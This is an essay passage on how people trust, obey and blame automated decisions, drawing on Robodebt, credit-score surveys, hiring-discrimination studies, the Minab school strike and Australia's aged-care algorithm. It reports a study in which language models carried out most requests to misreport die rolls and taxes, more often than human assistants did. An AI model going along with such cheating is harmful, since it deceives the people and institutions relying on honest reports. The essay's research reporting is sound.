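A reason may make a decision more acceptable even if it contains no information. The usual evidence is a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues, in which a researcher asked 120 people at a library photocopier for permission to go first. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) gives the figures for requests to copy five pages. With no reason, 60 per cent of people agreed, compared with 94 per cent when the researcher claimed to be in a rush and 93 per cent when the researcher said "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. For twenty pages, the empty reason worked no better than none.

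Such a reason is called "placebic", after the placebo. The photocopier experiment measured compliance, and a person can let someone copy five pages without believing anything about the reason.

Eiband and colleagues tested the idea with an app that recommends meals. They asked 30 people, all with a background in IT, to plan meals for a mother who dislikes salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people got no explanations. Ten got placebic ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The other ten got real explanations of what the app calculated and with how much certainty.

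| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

This is one of the few experiments to measure both belief and compliance. Nearly everyone who read an empty explanation said they trusted the algorithm, but most of them still refused to serve the salad. The difference in trust is unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference in salads is less certain. If four of the twenty people in the first two groups would have picked salad whatever they read, all four would have landed in the same group about 9 per cent of the time.

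The placebic text also included a promise. People read that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". The second half of that sentence is the placebo, and the group without explanations never saw the promise in the first half. Some of those who chose the salad said they had wanted the best result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise instead of to the word "algorithm" or the presence of a reason.

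Later studies have found mixed results for empty explanations. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites an experiment with a system that recommended healthy choices, where empty explanations increased trust if people thought a human had written them, but not if they thought a machine had. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, taught chess tactics to online workers. After a wrong move, some learners read that the recommended move was "the most advantageous", while others read that it "forks the king and rook with your pawn", meaning it attacks both pieces at once. Learners were about equally satisfied with both kinds of explanation, and the paper concludes that most explanations increase satisfaction, whatever their quality.

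*Beyond Satisfaction* reports that learners who received the useful explanations did significantly better on later puzzles than those who received the empty ones. If people are equally satisfied with an explanation that helps them and one that doesn't, an institution can't use a satisfaction survey to find out whether its letters help.

None of these experiments gave people a decision to contest. *Dice in the Black Box* (2018) comes closer. It reports that people hesitated to correct KnowMe, a program that inferred their personalities, even when they disagreed with its description of them or thought it made them look bad. The paper calls this "over-acceptance of algorithmic authority", but people who disagreed with a description didn't believe it, and may simply not have thought it worth disputing. The difference between believing a result and leaving it unchallenged matters much more when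 the program's output is a debt.

### Credit scores and car insurance

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan, mostly from her record of borrowing and paying bills. Many American car insurers also use credit scores to set prices. Kiviat (2021), in *Which Data Fairly Differentiate?*, asked 1,095 people, a sample designed to represent American adults, how fair it was for lenders and car insurers to use various kinds of information, sixteen for each type of company. She told them that the companies had done statistical analysis and that each kind of information helped predict missed payments or insurance claims.

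This is a good test of whether an appeal to mathematics persuades people, because everyone received the same appeal for every kind of information. It persuaded them more for some uses than for others. While 68 per cent thought it fair for lenders to use credit scores or reports, only 36 per cent thought it fair for car insurers to use them. For speeding tickets, the figures were 75 per cent for insurers and 33 per cent for lenders. Three things that people supposedly do by choice (visiting websites, posting on social media and buying groceries) ranked near the bottom for fairness, alongside race and sex.

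Some respondents mentioned the statistics when they explained an answer, but far more looked for a reason that made sense to them, such as that someone who pays the television bill late might repay a loan late too. Respondents who thought a use was unfair most often complained that it lumped together people who had behaved differently. One wrote about insurers tracking night driving, "A person might have to work 3rd shift or be a drug dealer." The delivery firm's penalty has the same fault, since it treats eight months of caring for a parent like eight months of anything else.

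In 2008, a spokesperson for American Express defended the use of customers' shopping habits to set credit limits by saying "it's purely math". Kiviat's results suggest this defence is weak on its own. She found that insurers had more success with American policymakers when they argued that credit scores reveal personal responsibility, which gives people a moral explanation as well as a correlation.

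According to The Society Pages' summary of her earlier study, *The Moral Limits of Predictive Practices* (2019), those policymakers objected to the scores when they conflicted with their ideas of good and bad behaviour, not because the scores were mysterious. Some wanted exemptions for customers whose credit had suffered after the death of a spouse or child, a judgement they could make without knowing how the scores weighted bereavement.

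A survey by the Insurance Research Council, an industry body, seems to contradict Kiviat's findings. Most of its more than 7,000 respondents agreed with using credit-based insurance scores after reading that many studies had shown their predictive power. Kiviat's respondents had also read that the information was predictive, but only on the companies' word. Independent studies may be more convincing than a company's own analysis. People can also agree with a practice without calling it fair, and an industry body may word its questions to get agreement.

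Both surveys measured what people believe about a practice, not how they judge their own scores. We also can't infer what people believe from what they buy, because almost every American state requires drivers to have insurance. A driver who thinks credit-based pricing is outrageous will probably pay for it anyway.

### How Robodebt created false debts

The largest known case of people complying with a wrong calculation is the Australian government programme that the public called Robodebt. People in Australia who receive certain benefits must report their earnings every fortnight, because each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office keeps yearly totals. From early 2015, the government compared the two sets of records to find people it might have overpaid. Services Australia, the agency that administers benefits, lists the programme's successive official names,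 which include "Employment Income Confirmation" and "Check and Update Past Income". None of them mentions an algorithm, and they make the programme sound like routine paperwork.

Barnold Law's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reproduces an official inquiry's account of the method. When the records did not match, the government asked the person to explain the difference. If she did not respond, it could recalculate her benefits as if she had earned her yearly income in equal fortnightly amounts. To prevent this, she might have to find payslips from years earlier.

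An invented example shows how this created a debt. Mia earns $1,600 a fortnight for the first half of the year and claims no benefit. Then she loses her job, correctly reports that she has no earnings, and receives a benefit of $500 a fortnight. Under this simplified benefit, she can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any of it, and loses 50 cents for every dollar she earns above that.

| Per fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
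|---|---|---|
| What Mia really earned | $1,600 | $0 |
| Benefit she received | none | $500 |
| Earnings after averaging | $800 | $800 |
| Benefit she was supposedly due | none | $150 |

Mia's income for the year is 13 × $1,600, or $20,800, and dividing it by 26 gives $800 a fortnight. Someone who earned $800 in a fortnight would lose (800 − 100) × 0.5, or $350, of that fortnight's benefit. The government concludes that it overpaid Mia by $350 thirteen times and sends her a bill for $4,550. The yearly total and the arithmetic are right, but Mia owes nothing because she earned all the money in fortnights when she wasn't claiming.

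Averaging gives the correct answer for somebody with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the inquiry, explained on Austaxpolicy that many people on benefits have earnings that vary. Students were especially exposed to errors because the academic year and the tax year don't coincide. A student who finished her course and started a full-time job could have part of her new salary counted as income for the months when she was studying.

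The method was no harder than the delivery firm's five rules. Anyone with a calculator could have done it, so it was opaque only if nobody explained it. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision Overview of Final Report* (2024), a summary from the country's financial regulator, adds that the scheme did not comply with the Social Security Act's rules for calculating income.

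### Why people paid

The government raised an estimated $1.73 billion in false debts against about 433,000 people, or about $4,000 each, according to *Accountability and justice*, a parliamentary report that called for a Royal Commission. (The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims at more than 500,000.) The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, to repay almost $752 million. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement in 2021, he described nearly the same sum as money the government had recovered from them.

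On these figures, 88 per cent of the people with false Robodebt debts paid at least part of them, about $2,000 on average. Their payments do not show that they believed the calculations. JURIST's *Australia Robodebt royal commission hands down findings, recommends referrals for prosecution* (2023) quotes the Royal Commission's finding that Robodebt was a "crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" and "made many people feel like criminals".

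Some people presumably believed they owed the money. Someone who had reported irregular earnings for years might well think she had made a mistake, particularly if the government seemed sure of it. The totals do not show how many people believed this, or how many had doubts but never challenged the debt.

The evidence is better on what kept people from contesting their debts. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* explains that some people could not answer the letters because of disadvantage, disability or distress. Officials were supposed to flag their files so that the scheme would exclude them or give them more help, but they did so inconsistently, and the flags often lapsed. Debt collectors had an incentive to mention everything the government could do to people who didn't pay.

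The recommendations of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) point to the same obstacles. They ask the agency to:

- explain its processes in plain language and avoid wording that adds to the shame of receiving benefits
- stop vulnerability markings from expiring automatically
- give people a proper chance to challenge a debt before anyone tries to collect it
- refrain from collecting a debt while the person is disputing it, unless the law expressly allows it

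The Commission also recommends that the successor to Australia's administrative tribunal publish significant first-instance rulings on social security. People could appeal their Robodebts to the old tribunal, whose members repeatedly rejected income averaging, but as Community Legal Centres Australia notes, these rulings did not stop the scheme. Without publication, one person could defeat averaging while the next person with the same kind of debt never heard about it. Unlike the Houston teachers, who went to court together through their union, people with Robodebts initially faced the government one at a time.

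Public disbelief did not stop the Robodebt scheme quickly either. It was under heavy criticism by the end of 2016, according to a summary of the Royal Commission's report, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaged income until November 2019. In 2020 it settled the class action and reduced the debts to zero.

Robodebt is therefore weaker evidence for the authority of mathematics than it first appears. Calculation let the government raise debts on a scale that staff checking payslips by hand could hardly have matched. But the government collected the money by requiring people to disprove the debts, which they often couldn't do, and by sending debt collectors. These methods would have worked even on people who thought the sums were absurd.

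### If people did accept a score

Even if all 433,000 people had believed the government's figures and paid willingly, they would still have paid money they didn't owe, under an unlawful scheme. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (Stone and Mittelstadt, 2024) distinguishes the two kinds of legitimacy at issue here. A decision-maker has *descriptive* legitimacy if the public believes it is entitled to its power, and *normative* legitimacy if it really is entitled. Stone and Mittelstadt criticize research on automated decisions for often measuring public belief and then treating the results as if they settled whether the decision-maker is entitled to its power.

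Surveys are a practical shortcut if the public is usually a reasonable judge. Stone and Mittelstadt agree that the public is often right, but mention that people regarded Enron and Volkswagen as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They expect automated systems to mislead people more often than most institutions do. They give three reasons: people seldom re-examine something that has become part of daily life, companies often keep their systems secret, and automation creates an illusion of objectivity. Experiments on labels give only patchy support for the last reason, but the argument doesn't need it, because people can't judge systems they can't inspect.

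Wang's experiment suggests a further problem with relying on public opinion. Passing led workers to rate the algorithm about 1.03 points fairer, so the average rating depends on how many people pass. If an organisation raised its pass rate from 50 to 90 per cent, the average should rise by 0.4 × 1.03, or about 0.41 points. It would gain as much by switching from an algorithm with very unequal error rates to one that treated every group alike. An organisation could therefore keep its fairness rating steady by lowering the threshold and leaving the bias in place.

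Disapproval is also an unreliable sign that an institution lacks authority. Most of Kiviat's respondents did not think it fair for car insurers to use credit scores, but an insurer may still be entitled to use them where the law allows. Stone and Mittelstadt accept that a company that already has legitimate power to set prices or choose staff does not necessarily need new permission to use a computer. They are more concerned about automation that gives somebody new power. When courts adopted COMPAS, for example, Northpointe gained an influence over defendants' liberty that had previously belonged to the state.

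Stone and Mittelstadt discuss three theories of what could entitle anyone to such power. The first is consent, which they argue often fails for automated systems because people don't know what they are agreeing to and can't realistically refuse. Paying a Robodebt was not consent in any useful sense. The second theory requires decision-makers to justify their power by reasons that everyone could reasonably accept. Stone and Mittelstadt think this has a role but will leave many questions about automated systems unanswered. They are cautiously optimistic about the third, on which power is legitimate if people have authorised it through democratic procedures.

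Public opinion still matters on the democratic theory, but it has to work through elections and laws. Stone and Mittelstadt also value it as a source of pressure, since campaigners can force a company to change a practice that customers dislike. But democratic authorisation requires more than an elected government's approval. Ministers in Australia's elected government defended Robodebt for years, although officials calculated people's income by a different method from the one Parliament had set in the Social Security Act.

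## Whether blame moves from people to the system

Critics expect a system to draw blame away from whoever chose it. Many people were angry about the Robodebts by the time the Australian government reduced them to zero, and they could blame the ministers who defended the scheme, the staff who sent the letters, or the computer that compared the records. Psychologists have tested the critics' claim with invented cases in which either a person or a machine does the same wrong, and economists have tested it by letting volunteers reward or punish one another with real money.

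### Outrage at a hiring algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, reports eight studies modelled on a hiring tool that Amazon built and scrapped because it marked down women. In most of the studies, a fictional technology company, AeonTech, hires almost no women. An audit traces this to the first stage of hiring, where either a human resources specialist or a self-learning algorithm systematically gives women's applications fewer stars.

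In the main test, 770 Americans rated their outrage at this discrimination from 0 to 100. The average was 61 for the algorithm and 73 for the specialist, a gap of 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers had started with 240 people, found a difference that could have been due to chance, and recruited more. Adding people after looking at the results makes a false positive more likely, but the final gap is too large for that to explain it. Five further experiments found gaps between 0.26 and 0.80 standard deviations. The smallest gap was in the largest sample, which had about 1,500 British people.

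People seem to be less outraged because they see less prejudice. In another study, participants rated the algorithm's motives as less prejudiced than the specialist's (54 versus 72) and its behaviour as more objective (51 versus 25), although both had treated women identically. This result is close to what the critics claim, but Bigman and colleagues do not call the reaction irrational. An algorithm doesn't dislike women, so people who are outraged only by malice have less reason to be outraged. They are mistaken only if they also excuse the people who built or bought the tool.

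Naming the people behind an algorithm can bring the outrage back. In a study with 783 participants, average outrage on a seven-point scale was 5.85 for a human who discriminated and 5.52 for an algorithm of unknown origin. When the algorithm came from a company known for treating women badly, outrage rose to 5.83, almost the same as for the human. When it came from a company founded by women that paid both sexes equally, outrage fell to 4.96. A buyer could therefore limit the damage to its own reputation by choosing a well-regarded supplier, even if the tool were just as unfair.

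Participants who read that the algorithm was "a mathematical process" were, on average, just as outraged as those who read that it was like a human being who forms tastes and opinions. Both groups averaged 52. The humanlike description did make people see more prejudice, which should have made them angrier, so something else about a humanlike machine may have made them more forgiving. Nobody read a plain description, which would have been the best comparison for testing the critics' claim.

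Knowing more about the technology did not make people angrier at it. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, outrage at the machine fell further below outrage at the human for those who said they knew more about AI. But the employees were about equally likely to want the company to apologise, investigate itself and try to hire more women, whether a human or a machine had made the decision.

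Not every study finds that people see less prejudice in algorithms than in humans. *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans* (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022) reports four studies, with 1,252 people, in which participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who did the same thing. Bigman also worked on the studies that found less perceived prejudice, so rivalry between laboratories cannot explain the contradiction. Perhaps news stories about biased algorithms had taught some people to expect prejudice from them, but neither set of studies tested this.

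### Outrage at the company

These ratings mostly concern the discrimination itself, whereas the critics are worried about the institution behind it. Bigman and colleagues therefore asked 458 people how outraged they were at AeonTech's hiring practices, once after they learned who screened the applications and again after they learned about the discrimination:

| Who screened applications | Outrage before | Outrage after | Rise |
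|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 23.6 | 64.5 | 40.9 |
| HR specialist | 11.4 | 60.2 | 48.7 |

The researchers emphasise that outrage rose less when an algorithm had discriminated than when a person had. But it started higher with the algorithm, because people already disliked the idea of a machine screening applicants, and it ended no lower. The final level was about four points higher with the algorithm, which could be chance. AeonTech gained nothing by using one, since the final level of outrage is what matters to a company.

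When 211 people rated two companies side by side, using an algorithm did protect a company from some blame. Participants rated a discriminating company 54 out of 100 on a scale of blame, punishment and anger if it had used an algorithm, compared with 60 if it had used a person. Other participants read that the two companies had hired unusually many women, and they gave the one with the algorithm less credit, 42 compared with 51. This nine-point difference in credit was larger than the six-point difference in blame.

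The difference was largest when the researchers asked about legal liability. They told 225 men that rejected women were suing AeonTech for intentional discrimination, and asked how far they agreed that the company was liable. Agreement averaged 49 if an algorithm had marked the women down and 67 if a person had. This gap was partly justified, because the men had read that such a case requires proof of intentional prejudice, and a biased algorithm is weaker evidence of intent than a biased employee. American law also lets people sue over practices that unintentionally harm one group, but the study did not ask about such a case. It also did not include women, and in the British sample the algorithm reduced men's outrage at discrimination against women more than it reduced women's.

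### Hiding behind a machine

People can express outrage at an imaginary company without giving anything up. In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2022) gave 149 people at a German university money to take from or give to one another. Each participant solved ten visual puzzles, then decided whether a stranger's bonus should depend on the participant's own answers or a delegate's. The delegate was another participant for some and, for the rest, an algorithm built to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. A computer picked one answer at random, and the stranger got the bonus if that answer was correct.

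The strangers could then raise or lower the decision-maker's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for each possible case before they knew what had happened. These are the average changes in pay:

| Delegate available | Result | Used own answers | Delegated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Good | +€2.03 | +€2.09 | €0.07 |
| Human | Bad | +€0.73 | +€0.83 | €0.10 |
| Machine | Good | +€2.38 | +€2.70 | €0.32 |
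| Machine | Bad | +€0.85 | +€1.30 | €0.44 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041). Feier and colleagues conclude that people can avoid punishment for a bad result by delegating to a machine, but not to a person.

The evidence for this is thin. The researchers don't report a test of whether a machine shields people better than a human delegate does, which would mean comparing the €0.44 for the machine with the €0.10 for the human. Working back from their p-values, the gap of about €0.35 has a standard error of roughly €0.27, so a gap at least that large would appear about one time in five if there were no real difference. People who used the machine also earned €0.32 more after a *good* result, nearly as much as after a bad one, so the strangers may have approved of using the machine rather than blamed people less for a bad result. Even after a bad result, the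 strangers raised people's pay on average, so the delegators avoided a smaller bonus rather than a pay cut.

Participants did not try to use the machine to avoid blame. Of those who could delegate to it, 56 per cent did, compared with 46 per cent of those who could delegate to a person, a difference that could easily be chance. Participants mostly delegated when they doubted their own answers.

An official usually receives a recommendation and keeps the final decision. *Does AI and human advice mitigate punishment for selfish behavior* (2025) describes an experiment on this arrangement, in which people could pay to punish a decision-maker who had acted selfishly. They punished selfishness less if an adviser had recommended it, and more if the adviser had recommended generosity. The punishment did not depend on whether the adviser was a person or an AI, although people held the decision-maker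 more responsible for following selfish advice from an AI than from a person. If the same holds at work, a manager who ignores a sound recommendation risks more blame than one who never asked for it. A manager who follows a bad recommendation would be blamed somewhat less than one who acted without advice, but no less than if the recommendation had come from a human consultant.

Earlier results are also mixed. Feier and colleagues cite experiments in which people blamed a human less for wrongdoing when he had been monitoring an AI than when he had worked alone. They also cite an experiment by Strobel and Kirchkamp in which sharing a decision with a machine instead of a person did not significantly change how responsible or guilty people felt.

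### Cheating without asking for it

A system might also affect how people behave before anyone can blame them. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, used a standard test of honesty in which a participant sees ten rolls of a die and reports each one. A reported 1 pays one cent, a 6 pays six cents, and so on, so it pays to lie. Some of the 597 participants in the first study made the reports themselves. Others had a simple program do it and instructed it in one of three ways:

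| Who reported | What the participant had to do | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Type in each number | 95% |
| A program following rules | State what to report for each roll of the die | about 75% |
| A program trained on data | Pick one of three sets of example reports | about 50% |
| A program given a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

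A second study, in which people could choose whether to delegate, produced almost the same figures among those who did.

A participant who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, for example "if the die shows 2, report 6". With the dial, she only has to turn it toward profit. The ten rolls added up to 35. If her setting called for a total of 47, the program changed numbers at random until it had added 12. She got the extra 12 cents without deciding to misreport any particular roll, and could tell herself or others that she had only asked for a good return. Köbis and colleagues think this deniability makes cheating feel less wrong.

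The delivery firm's managers could do something similar. If they want fewer employees with caring duties, they can write the four-point penalty themselves, and somebody may ask them why. They can let a model learn it from old staff records. Or they can ask for a model that minimises absence and never mention carers. The applicant gets the same letter in all three cases, but the managers have less to admit with each method than with the one before.

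The 15 per cent figure probably exaggerates the effect of the dial. Only one of its seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who stopped one notch short of full accuracy counted as a partial cheat, and someone who clicked at random would have been classed as honest 14 per cent of the time. The rules do not have this problem, yet honesty still fell by 20 points when participants wrote them. This surprised the researchers, because writing a rule leaves no room for deniability. Delegating may therefore make people less scrupulous even when they have to spell out the lie. The researchers also asked participants about their moral emotions but found no clear pattern, so deniability remains a plausible but unconfirmed explanation.

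Vague instructions seem to matter more than whether a machine receives them. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, and they were not significantly more likely to ask this of a language model than of a human assistant. In a similar test with taxes, they told the machine to declare 82.9 per cent of their income and the human 85.0 per cent. No one tested the dial with a human assistant, but a sales director who tells her staff to hit a target and doesn't ask how is giving a similarly vague instruction.

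The human and machine assistants differed much more. Human assistants carried out between about 25 and 40 per cent of the requests for full cheating, even though refusing cost them money. The language models carried out between about 60 and 95 per cent. They included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old, and current models may behave differently. But when an employee refuses to falsify a report, her manager has to ask again more plainly, and a program that complies removes that step.

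### The nearest human

Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies how people work with automated systems, thinks blame often falls on a worker instead of the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) argues that when a complex system fails, the nearest worker takes the blame, even if she had little control over the system, while the technology and the people who designed and bought it keep their reputations. Elish compares the worker to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

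Her main example is the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the cooling water. The reactor shut itself down, as designed. Then a relief valve opened to release pressure and jammed, and cooling water drained away. The backup water could not get through because somebody had left another valve closed after a test two days earlier, and nothing in the control room showed that valve's position. The operators had to infer the water level from a tank that stayed full throughout. They concluded that there was too much water and switched off the backup pumps, and more than a third of the core melted.

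Two weeks later, a front-page headline in the Los Angeles Times read "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made the accident worse, and Elish does not deny it. But the plant's managers had ignored weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe, and its designers had built a control room that gave the operators wrong information. These were human errors too, though "human error" usually brings to mind the person at the controls.

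She sees the same pattern in a 2018 crash in Arizona, where a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a woman. An employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the employee, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. Some people blamed the machines instead. Feier and colleagues mention that Arizonans attacked other self-driving cars and harassed their passengers.

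Elish chose her cases because they illustrate the idea, so they show how blame can settle on an operator but not how often it does. The experiments in which people went easier on a human who monitored an AI suggest that it doesn't usually settle there. Her cases and the experiments are compatible, because a stranger reading a short story has no reason to protect the company, whereas managers and manufacturers do, and they usually give the press its first account of an accident. At the delivery firm, the junior manager with ten seconds per application could easily take the blame for results he had no time to check.

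### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American forces were choosing targets with the help of the Maven Smart System, software from the company Palantir. Maven combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. It is far more than a scoring tool, but the argument about Minab turns on the same question of who is to blame. So far the parties have given these answers:

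- President Trump at first blamed Iran.
- Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. They spoke to Bloomberg, whose findings Erfan (2026), in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, summarises in a newsletter hostile to the administration. Other press reports citing US officials add ignored warnings.
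- Iran's state broadcaster, in PressTV's *How US-Israeli war machine used AI and flawed intelligence* (2026), blamed AI-driven targeting that relied on outdated intelligence and had too little human oversight.
- Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026).
- Former officials told Newsweek that AI systems in the war had largely done what their programmers intended, and that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports this under a headline that points the other way.

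Erfan's and O'Connor's headlines both blame AI, but the articles describe decisions by people, who cut the staff and failed to replace the old images. Even "over-reliance on AI" is something people did. Boris Johnson had a motive for blaming a "mutant algorithm", but Erfan's headline gives the administration an excuse even though he wants to hold it to account.

By late March, *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) had reported a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. Palantir's denial and the officials' account can both be true, because software can work as designed on a record that is years out of date. A human analyst might have trusted the same record. The public does not know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether anyone compared it with a recent image,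 or who received the warnings. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

The pace of the war makes it harder to blame one analyst. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Many people worked on the targets at once and may have prepared some long before, so 86 seconds is not the time anyone spent on each target. But commanders chose the pace. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the military uses these systems mainly to generate as many targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

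The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* recommends that analysts know when to question a machine's suggestions. This is sensible if they have the time to do so and the authority to stop a strike. Otherwise, analysts would be the next to take the blame for the system's failures. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) criticises decisions made higher up. In March, the month after the strike, the Pentagon made Maven a long-term official programme, and no rule requires it to pause, allow an independent audit and account publicly after grave harm to civilians.

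## Whether those who use a score can be made to answer for it

American commanders can keep using Maven without explaining publicly what happened at Minab, because no rule requires an explanation. Governments that score their own citizens usually work under more rules. People can ask for a review, legislators can question officials, and a court can order somebody to explain a score. Australia's tool for allocating home care shows how much reviews and inquiries can achieve, and two rulings on credit scores by the EU's Court of Justice show what a court can add.

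### How answers become a funding level

Support at Home, which began on 1 November 2025, pays for help that lets older Australians stay in their own homes. Each person who qualifies for continuing help gets one of eight classifications, each with a quarterly budget, according to the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Support at Home program* (2026). *Support at Home classifications 1–8*, a page by the home-care provider Trilogy Care, lists annual budgets at launch from $10,731 at level 1 to $78,106 at level 8. The budget for level 4 was $7,730 a year more than for level 3.

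An assessor interviews the applicant, for up to three hours if her needs are complex, and enters the answers in the Integrated Assessment Tool (IAT). The assessor can also use 11 standard clinical instruments built into the tool. One algorithm then turns the answers into a funding level, and a separate one decides how urgently she needs the money. Papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom of information law describe three layers in the funding algorithm:

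1. what the person is able to do for herself
2. how well the help she already has meets her needs
3. "compounding factors", which make her case more complex than those of people who are otherwise similar

Section 81-10 of the Aged Care Rules 2025 sets out the first two layers. The third consists of regression equations with weights fitted to past cases. An official pointed out in an October 2025 email that the Rules did not include these equations.

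In an invented and much simpler version of these layers, a woman who can wash but not cook starts at level 3. Her daughter cooks for her, so her needs count as mostly met and she stays there. The third layer adds 0.4 for a recent fall and 0.3 for poor memory, and raises people by one level if their total reaches 0.8. She has both, so her total is 0.7 and she remains at level 3. If a fall counted for 0.5, she would move up a level and receive another $7,730 a year.

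Suppose the assessor also learns that the daughter is about to move away. He can write this in one of the tool's free-text boxes, but the algorithm does not use those boxes. Officials confirmed this at a Senate hearing reported in The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, and said the notes help the assessor write a support plan afterwards. The woman's plan may therefore mention her daughter's departure even though her budget was calculated without it.

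Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman* warns that the clinical instruments' own errors compound when an assessor combines several of them. If an assessor used five and each was independently right 95 per cent of the time, all five would be right only 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). A wrong answer doesn't always change the level, but a single one may change it when the person is near a threshold.

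### How assessors lost the override

The department began work on the tool in 2020. In 2022 it ran a small trial in which actors played older people, and the assessors could override the result. In 2023 it collected 22,002 real assessments in three months. It then hired the consultants Taylor Fry to judge whether these data were good enough to build a classification system.

Taylor Fry's review, one of the released papers, dealt mainly with a system that would run alongside human funding decisions. The consultants thought it prudent to operate such a system for a time before letting it affect anyone's money. They noted that assessors had rarely used the memory tests in the first half of the trial. Their review did not cover whether the tool would work well enough to replace a human decision-maker, and they urged the department not to rely on their opinion alone.

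Officials told the Senate that the government decided to remove the override in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget. The Medical Republic's *DoHDA nitpicks 'AI' v 'algorithm' rather than answer the question* found that the department's guide of May 2025 still let assessors override the tool. Providers and assessors said they learned of the change only a few days before the launch. The manual for 1 November let assessors override the tool to recommend residential care or a short-term programme, such as end-of-life care, but not to move anyone from level 3 to level 4.

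The department had prepared answers for staff who objected. One question it expected began, "We are removing the assessors ability to exercise clinical judgement". The suggested answer was that the algorithm drew on more than 22,000 assessments and that assessors would still use their judgement when completing the form. In another answer, the department confirmed that assessors could not override the result for First Nations people either.

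Officials gave a legal reason for the ban. Under the new Aged Care Act, a staff member called an assessment delegate formally decides each person's level but has to follow the Rules, and section 81-10 allows only the level the tool produces. This explains why a delegate had to accept the tool's result, but not why the government wrote the Rules that way. The government could also change the Rules, and in June 2026 it announced that it would amend them to give people with motor neurone disease urgent priority, according to HelloCare (2026).

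HelloCare also reports that officials removed human oversight without consulting providers or advocates, and that the department's secretary confirmed nobody had trialled the algorithm in its final form. In another HelloCare article (2026), a member of the group that worked on the design said they had meant to build a tool that included assessors' notes and adjustments. She now receives home care herself and says her support has effectively shrunk.

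### "Not aware of AI being used"

In November 2025 the trade publication Health Services Daily reported, under a headline that used the term "AI", that assessors could not correct even plainly wrong results. The department replied that it was "not aware of AI being used" in assessments and had no plans to introduce any. It said the IAT had a "classification algorithm". The Medical Republic noted that the department had not explained in its reply why the guidance had changed since May.

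The department was mostly right about the word. Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care* reports that the department describes the tool as rules-based rather than machine learning, and the Australian National Audit Office's *Aged Care Single Assessment System* also calls it a "rules-based algorithm". But the distinction is less clear than the department suggested. Fitting a regression to past cases is one of the simplest ways of getting a computer to find weights in data, and the department itself advertised the 22,000 assessments behind the algorithm. The name also makes no difference to a woman at level 3, because her assessor must obey the tool either way.

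Here "algorithm" was the more modest term. People in Langer's experiments trusted "an algorithm" more than "artificial intelligence" to evaluate staff, so the department may have gained some trust by insisting on the word. It more clearly benefited from the few days journalists spent discussing terminology.

The other phrase the government relied on was that the algorithm "does not replace assessor input". The aged care minister, Sam Rae, gave this reply when the independent MP Monique Ryan asked him on 9 February 2026 whether his reforms were "just 'robo aged care'" (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). HelloCare's *Aged Care Minister claims algorithm doesn't replace assessors* (2026) called the wording carefully crafted. The statement is true, because assessors supply the input, but Ryan had asked about the decision.

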